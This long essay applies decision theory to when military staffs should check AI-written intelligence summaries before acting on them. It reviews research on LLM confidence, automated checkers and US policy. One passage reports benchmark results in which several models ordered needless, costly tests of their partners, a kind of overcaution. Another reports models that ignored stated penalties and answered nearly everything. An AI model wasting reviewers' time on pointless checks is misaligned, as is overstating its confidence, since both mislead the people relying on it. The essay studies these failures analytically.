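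For two classes, Chow's rule is a special case of the *Corvina* calculation, with a loss of 1 for either mistake. If rejecting has a loss of 0.2, the machine should choose the first class when its probability is above 80%, choose the second when that probability is below 20%, and reject in between. "Reject" means declining to decide, so it corresponds to checking a summary rather than setting it aside. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is unnecessary. The machine should choose the first class whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

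Doctors face a problem closer to a military staff's, because their two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a diagnostic test, which splits that threshold in two. The doctor withholds treatment below the *testing threshold* and treats without testing above the *test-treatment threshold*. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide.

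*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas in terms of the benefit b of treating a sick patient and the loss l from treating a healthy one. Without a test, the treatment threshold is l / (l + b). With l = 100 and b = 60, this is 62.5%, and a perfect test with a cost of 2 has testing thresholds of 3.3% and 98%, as for the *Corvina*. The test cost includes any harm to the patient, such as the risk of an invasive procedure. A military check can do similar harm if questioning the port contact exposes the contact, or if a low pass by an aircraft warns the crew. A staff that counts only working hours will then check too much.

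Böttcher and Felder find part of the same calculation in an 1884 paper by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so probable that people should take precautions whatever the forecast. The upper threshold covers that case. For a staff, the equivalent is a claim so well supported that checking it would waste time.

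Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, extends the idea to a series of stages. Each stage ends in accepting, rejecting or declining to commit, and only the undecided cases go on to a more detailed description that takes more work to use. A staff follows this pattern when it reads the summary first, then the note behind it, and then looks for new evidence about the ship. Yao points out that whether this saves work depends on settling most cases early. If nearly every claim reaches the last stage, the earlier stages only add work.

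### A theorem for language-model output

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the three-way choice to LLMs. In the paper, *strong verification* is a reliable but resource-intensive judgement, such as a person's inspection. *Weak verification* is an automatic score between 0 and 1 that takes few resources to produce and estimates how likely a response is to be correct. The score could come from a second model or from asking the first model the same question several times. A policy uses the score to decide whether to accept the response, reject it or call for strong verification.

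The best policy minimises this sum:

> Pr(check) + λ₁ × Pr(accept | response wrong) + λ₂ × Pr(reject | response right)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties on error rates, and each check carries a penalty of 1. Dividing λ₁ by the share of responses that are wrong gives *a*, the penalty for each wrong response that the policy accepts. Dividing λ₂ by the share that are right gives *b*, the penalty for each right response that it rejects.

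The theorem assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that a share w of the responses with score w are correct. An optimal policy then has two thresholds. It rejects responses with scores below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest for strong verification. To prove this, Kiyani and colleagues compare the expected costs of the three actions at each score, which are 1 for verifying, a × (1 − w) for accepting and b × w for rejecting. The thresholds are 1 / b and 1 − 1 / a, provided the first is below the second. For the *Corvina*, dividing each loss by the cost of a check gives a = 100 / 2 = 50 and b = 60 / 2 = 30, so the thresholds are again 3.3% and 98%.

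They also give a formula for the average cost per response under the best policy, where W is the score of a randomly chosen response and E is the average over all of them:

> V = E[min{1, a × (1 − W), b × W}]

The formula measures the loss from vague scores, even when they are calibrated. Suppose half of all allegations are true, and a scorer gives every one of them 50%. Checking every allegation then gives the lowest expected loss, equal to one check per allegation. A second calibrated scorer gives 99% to half the allegations and 1% to the other half. The expected loss per allegation is 0.5 for acting on the first half and 0.3 for setting aside the second half, for an average of 0.4. This is 60% lower than with the first scorer and requires no checks.

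Kiyani and colleagues call the second scorer's advantage *sharpness*, meaning how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. They measured it on a set of mathematics problems as the average distance of the scores from 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. It was 0.467 on the easy problems, 0.448 on the medium ones and much lower on the hardest. If military summaries behave similarly, the scores will reduce checking least on difficult subjects, where the staff probably most wants help.

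Poor calibration is more dangerous than poor sharpness. A calibrated but vague score wastes time by sending too many claims to the checkers, while an overconfident score lets the staff act on claims that should have been checked. Suppose allegations about cargo with a score of 99% are true only 80% of the time. The staff will board on them unchecked, expecting a loss of 1 each time, when the true expected loss is 20 and checking would have reduced it to 2. Small errors near a threshold hardly matter. If the allegations are true 97% of the time, the expected loss from boarding unchecked is 3 instead of 2.

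A staff can try to correct the scores using past results. Fanconi and van der Schaar do this with 100 example questions before their system chooses between a small model, a larger one and a human expert. The correction depends on new claims resembling the examples. The theorem has the same weakness because it assumes calibration over one fixed population of responses. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, expect a cheap verifier's quality to vary with the subject and difficulty of the questions, so they use several verifiers, each with its own pair of thresholds. Kiyani and colleagues also offer an online algorithm that limits errors without assuming calibration.

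### Leaving the choice to the model

A staff could tell the model the stakes and let it decide when to stay silent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes such instructions for tests of language models. Under them, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. At t = 90%, the penalty is 9 points. For the *Corvina*, boarding without a check saves 2 if the allegation is true and adds 98 if it is false. The penalty is therefore 49 times the reward, which corresponds to t = 98%.

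The proposal does not set a value for t, because the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company that trains a model for millions of people cannot know each user's situation, such as whether one is about to board a ship.

Models have been poor at following instructions that set a penalty for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models from 2025 how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models kept answering almost everything, even when explicitly told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

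The results improved when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence that each model had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average normalised score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Even then, all ten models scored below 0, which is what a model would score by declining every question. A correct threshold can't make up for stated confidences that are far too high, as these were.

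Training can help a model follow a confidence target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced an earlier failure to a standard training step that rescales rewards and so usually removes the effect of a larger penalty. After changing that step, they trained a small model to adjust its answers to a target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. This is clear progress, but 81% is short of the 90% target and much further from the 98% needed to board the *Corvina* unchecked. For now, a staff should probably apply the threshold itself rather than leave that to the model, and treat the model's confidence as one more piece of evidence.

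### One summary, two uses

Suppose the summary with the 31% allegation reaches two officers. One is deciding whether to board the *Corvina* and should have someone check the allegation first. The other is writing a routine morning briefing and wants to include the line "An unverified report alleges prohibited cargo aboard the *Corvina*." If there is no prohibited cargo, including the line wastes a little of the readers' attention, a loss of 1. If there is prohibited cargo and the officer leaves the line out, the readers will be slower to notice later signs of it, a loss of 3.

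The threshold for including the line is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. At 31.25%, the expected loss is 0.69 if the second officer includes the line and 0.94 if the officer leaves it out. A check would add a loss of 2, more than either, so the officer should include the line unchecked. Both officers are right, although they have the same text from the same model and hold the same probability, because they differ only in how they will use the text.

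The right choice can also change during the day. If the *Corvina* is about to enter a port where nobody can board it, a guilty ship might have a 50% chance of getting away while the staff checks. Checking then has an expected loss of 2 + 0.5 × 60 × p, and the band for checking shrinks to between 6.7% and 75%. An officer who is 92% sure the ship is guilty should check in the morning, when there is plenty of time, but should board in the afternoon if the ship is about to escape. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a similar shift in medicine, where the treatment threshold depends on how ill the patient is, since withholding treatment from a severely ill patient does more harm, and changes as the patient improves or gets worse.

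A staff can therefore decide to rely on a particular claim for a particular use at a particular time, but declaring the model trustworthy doesn't settle the matter. Commanders may disagree about the losses, but a new use requires a new decision even if they agree. The line in the morning briefing was worth including because a mistake there would do little harm. That reason no longer applies if another officer later copies the line into a request to board, and its appearance in the briefing is no evidence that anybody checked it.

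## What a human check is worth and how deep it should go

The last section mostly assumed a perfect check. A real checker might telephone the port and reach a clerk who is mistaken, or study a photograph of the wrong ship. Two numbers describe such a check. One is the share of true claims that it confirms. The other is its *false-confirmation rate*, the share of false claims that it wrongly passes as true. Suppose the staff's ordinary check on the *Corvina* confirms 95% of true allegations and 10% of false ones, and still costs 2. (All the *Corvina* figures below are illustrative.)

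### Perfect and imperfect information

The *expected value of perfect information* is how far the expected loss would fall if the staff could learn the truth before choosing. For the officer with a 31% probability, the best choice without a check is to leave the ship alone, with an expected loss of 18.75. Knowing the truth would reduce that loss to 0, so perfect information is worth 18.75.

The *expected value of sample information* is the same quantity for evidence that can mislead. The name comes from statistical sampling. Raiffa and Schlaifer applied utility and subjective probability to sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, a reissue). *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with developing the broader theory of information value in 1966. Neither value includes the cost of getting the information, so the staff subtracts it afterwards.

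To value the ordinary check, the officer works out what the staff would do after each result. If the check confirms the allegation, the probability rises from 31% to 81%. That is above the 62.5% action threshold, so the staff boards. If the check does not confirm it, the probability falls to 2.5% and the staff leaves the ship alone. The staff can then go wrong in two ways:

> Guilty ship, not confirmed: 0.3125 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.94
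>
> Innocent ship, wrongly confirmed: 0.6875 × 0.10 × 100 = 6.88

The check lowers the total from 18.75 to 7.81, so it is worth 10.94 to the staff, or 8.94 after subtracting its cost of 2.

Most of the remaining loss comes from false confirmations. Halving the false-confirmation rate to 5% would reduce the loss by another 3.44, while confirming every true allegation would reduce it by only 0.94. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a paper on automatic checking, similarly treats passing an unsupported claim as worse than refusing a supported one, because the first "ships a hallucination with an approval stamp on it" while the second leads to a retry or a hedge.

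An officer will rarely know these rates precisely. De Neufville warns in the MIT lecture *Information Collection* that a full analysis of this kind can't be accurate even when the mathematics is right, because it relies on assumed probabilities for the test results. De Neufville recommends calculating the value of perfect information as a quick upper bound on the value of a check. At a probability of 2.5%, for example, perfect information is worth only 1.5, so an officer can rule out any check that costs 2 without estimating how good the checker is.

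### When a check cannot change the decision

After the same allegation on an unfamiliar topic, the officer's probability was 8%. The ordinary check is then worth nothing, because the staff would leave the ship alone whatever the result. Confirmation would raise the probability to 46%, still below the action threshold, and failure to confirm would lower it to 0.5%.

The officer would learn a lot from the check, but the expected loss from leaving the ship alone would still average 5, as it was before the check. The officer would get a confirmation 17% of the time, and the expected loss would then be 27.8. The other 83% of the time, it would be 0.3.

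The result holds for any check that leads to the same action whatever it finds. Let z be a possible state of the world, o a possible result of the check, and a the action that is best after every result. The average expected loss after the check is:

> Σₒ P(o) × Σ_z P(z | o) × L(a, z) = Σ_z P(z) × L(a, z)

The two sides are equal because, for each state z, adding up P(o) × P(z | o) over all the results gives P(z). The right-hand side is the expected loss of action a without a check. Action a must also have been the best choice beforehand, since an action that is at least as good as its rivals after every result is at least as good on average. The check therefore leaves the expected loss where it was, and the staff loses whatever it spent on checking. (A check may still help a staff learn how often its model errs, a benefit that does not show up in a single decision.)

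Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give a short proof of this kind for AI agents that must decide whether to recheck a stored fact, such as a delivery address. They warn programmers that if a program values a check by how much the check is expected to lower the risk of one fixed action, no check will ever appear worth making. The program has to compare the best action before the check with the best action after each result.

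A stricter check can be worth making in the 8% case. Suppose it still confirms 95% of true allegations but passes only 1% of false ones. Confirmation now raises the probability to 90%, so the staff would board. The expected loss falls from 5 to 1.17, so the check is worth 3.83, which is more than the loss of 3 from making it.

| Probability | Value of perfect information | Value of ordinary check | Value of stricter check | Best choice if the checks cost 2 and 3 |
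|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | Set aside |
| 8% | 5.0 | 0 | 3.8 | Stricter check |
| 31% | 18.8 | 10.9 | 17.1 | Stricter check |
| 92% | 8.2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | Ordinary check |
| 95% | 4.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | Act unchecked |

An ordinary check is worth making when the probability is between about 18% and 95%, compared with 3.3% to 98% for a perfect check at the same cost. The last row reverses a result from the previous section. An officer who is 95% sure after two independent allegations should make a perfect check but not an ordinary one, because the ordinary check would wrongly turn the staff away from 5% of guilty ships.

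Higher stakes don't always favour checking either. Suppose the probability stays at 31% and only the loss from boarding a harmless ship changes. If that loss is below about 5, the staff should board unchecked. Between 5 and about 230, it should use the ordinary check. Above 230, it should leave the ship alone without using that check, because the check's confirmations are wrong too often to justify the risk of boarding. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves a similar three-stage pattern for any imperfect check of this type. A staff facing very high stakes should therefore look for a better check before repeating its usual one. In this example, the stricter check stays worthwhile until the loss passes 2,000.

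### Two checks can be worth more than one

At 8%, the ordinary check is worth nothing if the staff has to stop after one, but it is worth something if a second check can follow. Suppose the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's. If the first check confirms the allegation, the officer's probability rises to 46%, well inside the band for checking. If the second confirms it too, the probability reaches 89% and the staff boards.

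The second check is necessary only 17% of the time, so checking adds an average loss of 2.34. The expected loss from wrong decisions falls to 1.40, for a total of 3.75. That is lower than the 5 for leaving the ship alone and the 4.17 for the stricter check.

A staff that considers checks one at a time will miss such pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where AI agents used software tools to carry out tasks. Their program allowed only 17% of the safe actions when it looked one check ahead, but all of them when it could look two checks ahead. It let no harmful action through in either case, though looking two checks ahead used far more resources for checking.

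More checks are not always better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses the case where a person questions a model and checks the details before deciding whether to accept its claim. Each extra check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim, but also the chance of accepting a true one. A review therefore has both a minimum and a maximum useful length.

The same thing happens with the *Corvina* at 31%. If the staff boards only when every check confirms the allegation, the expected loss before costs is 7.81 with one check, 2.52 with two and 2.74 with three. The third check adds more expected loss by wrongly clearing guilty ships than it removes by protecting innocent ones. A Bayesian officer would stop after two confirmations, because the allegation would then have a 98% probability of being true and the staff should board even if a third check did not confirm it.

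All of this depends on independent errors. A second officer who telephones the same mistaken clerk adds almost nothing.

### Four levels of verification

A staff can't calculate the value of every possible check, but it can agree on a few levels of effort and choose among them.

| Level | What a person does | Errors the person can find | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads the summary | Obvious contradictions | Nearly all |
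| Decisive claim | Finds the source passage behind the claim on which the decision depends | A fabrication, dropped qualifier, swapped entity or wrong number in that claim | Errors elsewhere, omissions, a false source |
| Every claim | Traces each claim to its source | The same errors anywhere in the summary | Omissions, unless the person also reads the sources in full; a false source |
| Independent work | Analyses the raw reports afresh, or collects new evidence | Omissions and weak inferences through fresh analysis; a false source through new evidence | Errors common to both lines of work |

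The second and third levels concern only the summary. As the previous section showed, even if it matches the port contact's note, the probability is still too low for boarding.

Comparing the summary with the note can still be a good first step. For ships with a 1% prior, about a third of the allegations have no basis in the note, and the staff can drop those without investigating the ship. Suppose the comparison adds 0.5 to the expected loss and the stricter check on the ship adds 3. Checking the ship immediately gives a total expected loss of about 4.6. Comparing the summary with the note first, and checking the ship only if the note contains the allegation, lowers it to about 3.8.

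Tracing every claim makes more sense when nobody knows which claim will matter, as with a summary stored in a database for other officers. It takes time, so a busy staff may prefer to check a sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a reader should have in a text that passes such a check. Their model compares a text with no false claims to one with a fixed number of them, which the reader initially considers equally likely. A checker who makes no mistakes examines a few claims at random and passes the text if all of them hold up.

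When a checker examines a fixed number of claims, a pass is weaker evidence for a long summary than for a short one. A summary with 2 false claims out of 10 passes a check of 5 claims 22% of the time, while one with 2 false claims out of 80 passes 88% of the time. A reader who learns that the summary passed should therefore be 82% confident in the short one but only 53% confident in the long one. To reach 80% confidence, the checker must examine 5 of the 10 claims or 40 of the 80.

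Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on texts they built by combining labelled claims from two public fact-checking datasets, not on real summaries. Their model also treats all claims as equally important, which they rarely are in a military staff. If a decision depends on one claim out of 80, a random check of 5 will miss that claim 94% of the time, so the officer should look it up directly.

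### The cost of delay

Checking takes time as well as labour, and a slow check can be worse than a faster, less accurate one. An old US military briefing, *Commander's Intelligence Requirements*, notes that information 24 hours old may be good enough for a theatre headquarters, while information 15 minutes old may be too old for a battalion.

Suppose the ordinary check on the *Corvina* takes one hour and the stricter one takes six, because it needs an aircraft. If the ship is guilty, it has some chance of getting away during each hour of waiting, and if it does, the staff suffers the full loss of 60. The next table gives the total expected loss at a probability of 31%, including the loss from checking itself.

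| Added chance of escape per hour | Ordinary check, one hour | Stricter check, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 point | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 points | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| 10 points | 11.6 | 15.3 |

The stricter check is better as long as the chance of escape grows by less than about 6 percentage points an hour. Above that rate, the staff should use the quicker check, even though it passes ten times as many false allegations. Both are still better than leaving the ship alone, at 18.75, or boarding immediately, at 68.75.

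A commander can sometimes make delay less harmful without acting on the claim. For example, following the *Corvina* at a distance might reduce the chance of escape enough to leave time for the aircraft. Sending the boarding party towards the ship also saves time but makes the operation harder to stop.

### Which claim to check first

A staff with many unchecked claims should start with the one whose check would reduce expected loss the most per hour of work. This is often not the most doubtful claim. The officer may have no idea whether the *Corvina*'s hull was repainted last year, but checking is worth nothing if the answer wouldn't change what anyone does.

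Army intelligence staffs already have a procedure for connecting questions to decisions. Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025), in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, describe how planners link the commander's main intelligence questions to *decision points*. Those questions are often too broad for daily work, so the staff breaks them into requests for particular information at a specific time and place. A request to check a summary could follow the same form. For example, "Find out by 1800 whether the crates loaded on 3 May contained prohibited cargo" is better than "Verify the report on the *Corvina*" because the checker knows what would change the decision and when the answer stops being useful.

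Sometimes several claims must all be true before the staff can act. To board the *Corvina*, for example, the staff must have identified the right ship, and that ship must be carrying prohibited cargo. If either claim turns out to be false, the staff won't board and need not check the other. If the checks are perfect and the claims are independent, the staff minimizes expected effort by starting with the claim that has the highest ratio of the chance of being false to the effort of checking it.

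Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ship is not the *Corvina*, and checking its identity costs 0.2. The ratio of the chance of error to the cost of checking is 0.5. The cargo allegation has a 69% chance of being false, but checking it costs 2, so its ratio is 0.34. The staff should therefore check the ship's identity first, even though it doubts that claim least.

### Letting a model decide when to check

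A language model could in principle make these choices for a busy staff. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how well seven models decide when to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions, and stated the probabilities and costs in the prompt. Because the rules were complete, they could calculate the best action at every step.

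In 74 of the scenarios, a model first decided whether to pay for a test of one of two partners. The test was worth paying for in 42 of these and a waste in the other 32.

| Model | Needless tests, out of 32 | Useful tests skipped, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
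| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The main problem was needless testing, though models sometimes made other mistakes, such as testing the wrong partner. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value even before the fee, because no result could have lowered the later losses. Others were useful but worth less than the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that had a fee of 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

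Giving the models better probabilities improved their decisions only slightly. Chu and Huang supplied the exact posterior probabilities in 24 scenarios, so the models only had to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three others wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong that it had previously got right.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the other models, choosing the best action at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios. So a model can make such choices nearly perfectly when given the rules, but a staff has no such rules to give it. For example, nobody can tell the model the true false-confirmation rate of a telephone call to a port. Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so the results do not show how much a model's choices vary between attempts.

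A staff that wants a model to decide when to check should at least test that particular model on cases with known answers. Needless checks are dangerous, even if they look cautious, because they occupy people who should be checking something else. It may be safer to have the model list the claims an action depends on and have an ordinary program calculate which checks are worthwhile.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* tests a system of roughly this kind. In the main simulated environment, the system spent 34% less on checking than a fixed selection of checks and let no harmful action through. In a second environment, which tested only part of the system, harmful actions got through in about 8% of cases. Both environments used the same arithmetic, but the estimates fed into it may not have fit the second one.

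### Why automatic checkers raise so many false alarms

A staff can also use an automatic checker to examine every claim and send only the suspicious ones to a person. But if errors are uncommon, most of the checker's alarms can be false, for the same reason that most allegations of rare cargo were false.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this for citations in scientific papers, where a checker must decide whether a reference is genuine. Its benchmark contains 2,526 references, some real and some with errors such as an invented title or the wrong authors. The paper also calculates what would happen if only 2% of references were bad, which Kim et al. consider realistic for conference submissions. The next table applies the paper's rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are bad.

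| Checker | Bad references caught | False alarms | Bad references missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 10 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 2 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 3 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 2 | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 catch about the same number of bad references, but DeepSeek would leave a person more than four times as many references to examine. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that the rate of false alarms largely determines whether a checker is practical when reviewers are scarce. They add that catching more errors matters more when missing one would do serious harm, or when people can easily filter out the false alarms.

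Even a checker whose alarms are mostly wrong can be useful. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the checker, a person would examine 169 references rather than 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 bad ones. If similar rates held for claims in a summary, a flagged claim would have an 11% chance of being false and an unflagged one about 0.2%. If a perfect human check counted as a loss of 2, checking a flagged claim would be worthwhile when the loss from acting on the claim when it was false was above about 19. For an unflagged claim, the threshold would be about 880. An officer would check only the flagged claims before a boarding.

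Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though any one database is often missing real papers. In a separate test with three databases, flagging a reference when any of them lacked it gave a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut that rate to 5%, but also cut the share of bad references caught from 84% to 25%. A staff would face the same choice when a ship is missing from one register.

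Kim and colleagues got much better results by combining two checkers. A rule-based program examined every reference and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model with database access. The best version caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. They regard this performance as an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even at those rates, if 2% of references were bad, nearly two out of three alarms would be false.

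Recent material was harder for most of the models. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41% on papers from 2021–2023 and 76% on papers from 2024–2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no change. Checking references is a much narrower task than checking intelligence, but nearly everything in a current intelligence summary is newer than the model's training data. A staff should therefore measure an automatic checker's false alarms on true reports of recent events before relying on it.

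## Fixed rules for checking everything or accepting errors for speed

Measuring a checker's false alarms takes time and a supply of past reports with known answers. A commander who has neither can use a fixed rule instead, either checking every AI-assisted summary or letting summaries go out unchecked to save time. In 2026, senior people in Washington argued for positions close to each of these.

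### What the intelligence directives require

US intelligence agencies already follow fixed rules for written analysis, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also consider other explanations, particularly when an unlikely event would have grave results.

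The directive also defines seven probability bands, including "unlikely" (20–45%), "likely" (55–80%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). These are far better than "may", but some are too wide for the decisions that depend on them. The *Corvina*'s action threshold of 62.5% falls inside "likely", so an officer who reads that prohibited cargo is likely aboard can't tell whether boarding has the lower expected loss. Similarly, the 98% threshold above which a perfect check is no longer worth making falls inside "almost certain".

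Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find the document. The endnote should cite the most original usable source. An analyst who learned about the *Corvina*'s crates from a model's summary should therefore cite the port contact's note. Agencies must also keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and the directive's examples include a chat session transcript. (In 2015 the drafters presumably had human conversations in mind, but the rule suits chatbots well.)

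Neither text mentions AI or requires a second person to check each claim. The endnotes mainly make checking faster, because a checker can go straight to the right passage. But Directive 206 covers only the types of product that each agency designates. In a crisis or an urgent military operation, it also lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. A staff that must decide within hours whether to board a ship could therefore receive the endnotes weeks after its decision.

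### The case for checking everything

In September 2026, after CNN reported the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", particularly when the product might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. The senators accept that AI has appropriate uses in analysis. They asked inspectors general to investigate the near-boarding, the Minab strike and any serious undisclosed targeting failures.

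No staff can meet a standard of zero errors if it is taken literally. If each check independently misses 10% of false claims, two checks miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Adding checks never brings the rate to zero, so a command that insisted on zero would never publish anything. The standard makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, which treats every error as someone's failure and requires someone to explain it.

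Universal checking makes such explanations easier to get. If a named person signs for each summary, an inspector can later find out whether that person opened the sources. Under the Bayesian method, the inspector would have to decide whether an officer's estimate of 8% was reasonable at the time. Records of AI use may also be incomplete. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI results they rely on to make decisions, but leaves each agency to judge when a use has become important enough to count.

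Checking before release also makes good statistical sense because one check serves every reader. Knowing the truth was worth only 0.69 to the officer who wanted to put an unverified line about the *Corvina* in a morning briefing, less than the 2 lost by checking. These numbers and those in the worked examples below are illustrative. If three officers face the same choice, the truth is worth 2.06 to them together, so the section that releases the summary should check the line even though no single officer should check it alone. The section also can't know whether someone will later copy the line into a request to board.

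A fixed rule with no exceptions is harder to bend under pressure because it gives the officer no estimate to adjust. Without such a rule, the officer who is 92% sure that the *Corvina* is guilty should still run a perfect check if the chance of the ship escaping during it is below about 11%, and should board immediately if the chance is higher. An officer who is eager to board can avoid the check by estimating that chance at 15% instead of 5%. Nobody could prove the estimate dishonest, and once the staff has boarded the ship, nobody will find out what the true chance was.

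### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, set the opposite priority in its AI strategy of 9 January, where Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law, and he lists testing and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. In remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth calls such barriers "operational risks".

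The strategy is about adopting software and does not recommend believing unchecked summaries, but its central argument, that delay is also dangerous, applies to summaries too. Suppose a summary includes a report that the *Corvina* has mined a channel that a convoy is about to enter, and the probability that the report is true is again 31%. Diverting the convoy needlessly has a loss of 5, and letting it sail into mines has a loss of 500. Diverting it immediately has an expected loss of 3.4, so an instant, perfect check with a loss of 2 would be slightly better. But if waiting for the check would leave even a 1% chance of the convoy hitting any mines that are there, the staff should divert it first and check afterwards. A strict rule against acting on unchecked summaries would prevent them from doing so.

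Directive 203 also supports this side of the argument. It requires analysts to deliver their work in time for the reader to act on it, and not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Checkers' hours are also limited, and the number of summaries will probably grow. According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the department plans to put commercial models on its classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis". People make mistakes too, and the outdated record behind the Minab strike went uncorrected through several human reviews. If a command requires checks only for AI-written text, its analysts may go back to writing their own summaries, which take longer and which nobody checks.

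Hegseth's argument that failure speeds up learning is weaker. It holds for software whose faults are visible, but a false sentence in a summary looks like a true one. A staff that never checks will learn about its model's errors mainly from disasters, so even a commander who cares only about speed should have people check a sample. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how quickly its flagship projects deploy, which gives people judged by speed a reason to think checks unnecessary. In March, Warner and five colleagues accepted rapid adoption as a legitimate aim but called the strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026).

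### What current policy requires

President Trump set the current US policy on AI in national security on 5 June, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test and verify their AI systems. Commanders remain accountable under it, though that passage covers civil liberties, censorship and surveillance rather than factual errors in intelligence.

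Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach than the administration's earlier one. Both may be right, because they are comparing the memorandum with different things. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a framework prohibiting certain uses of AI, as the campaign group EPIC points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

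Neither reading helps much with a particular summary. Testing shows how a system performs in general, but an officer needs to know about one claim. The memorandum gave officials until early September to issue a governance policy, and until early October to submit standard testing methods and develop a training curriculum. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines, and some of the results may be classified. Until something more specific appears, Directives 203 and 206 are the closest thing to a common US rule for AI-assisted intelligence products. NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, includes accountability, traceability and reliability among its principles of responsible use, but these are also general principles for systems rather than a procedure for checking a report.

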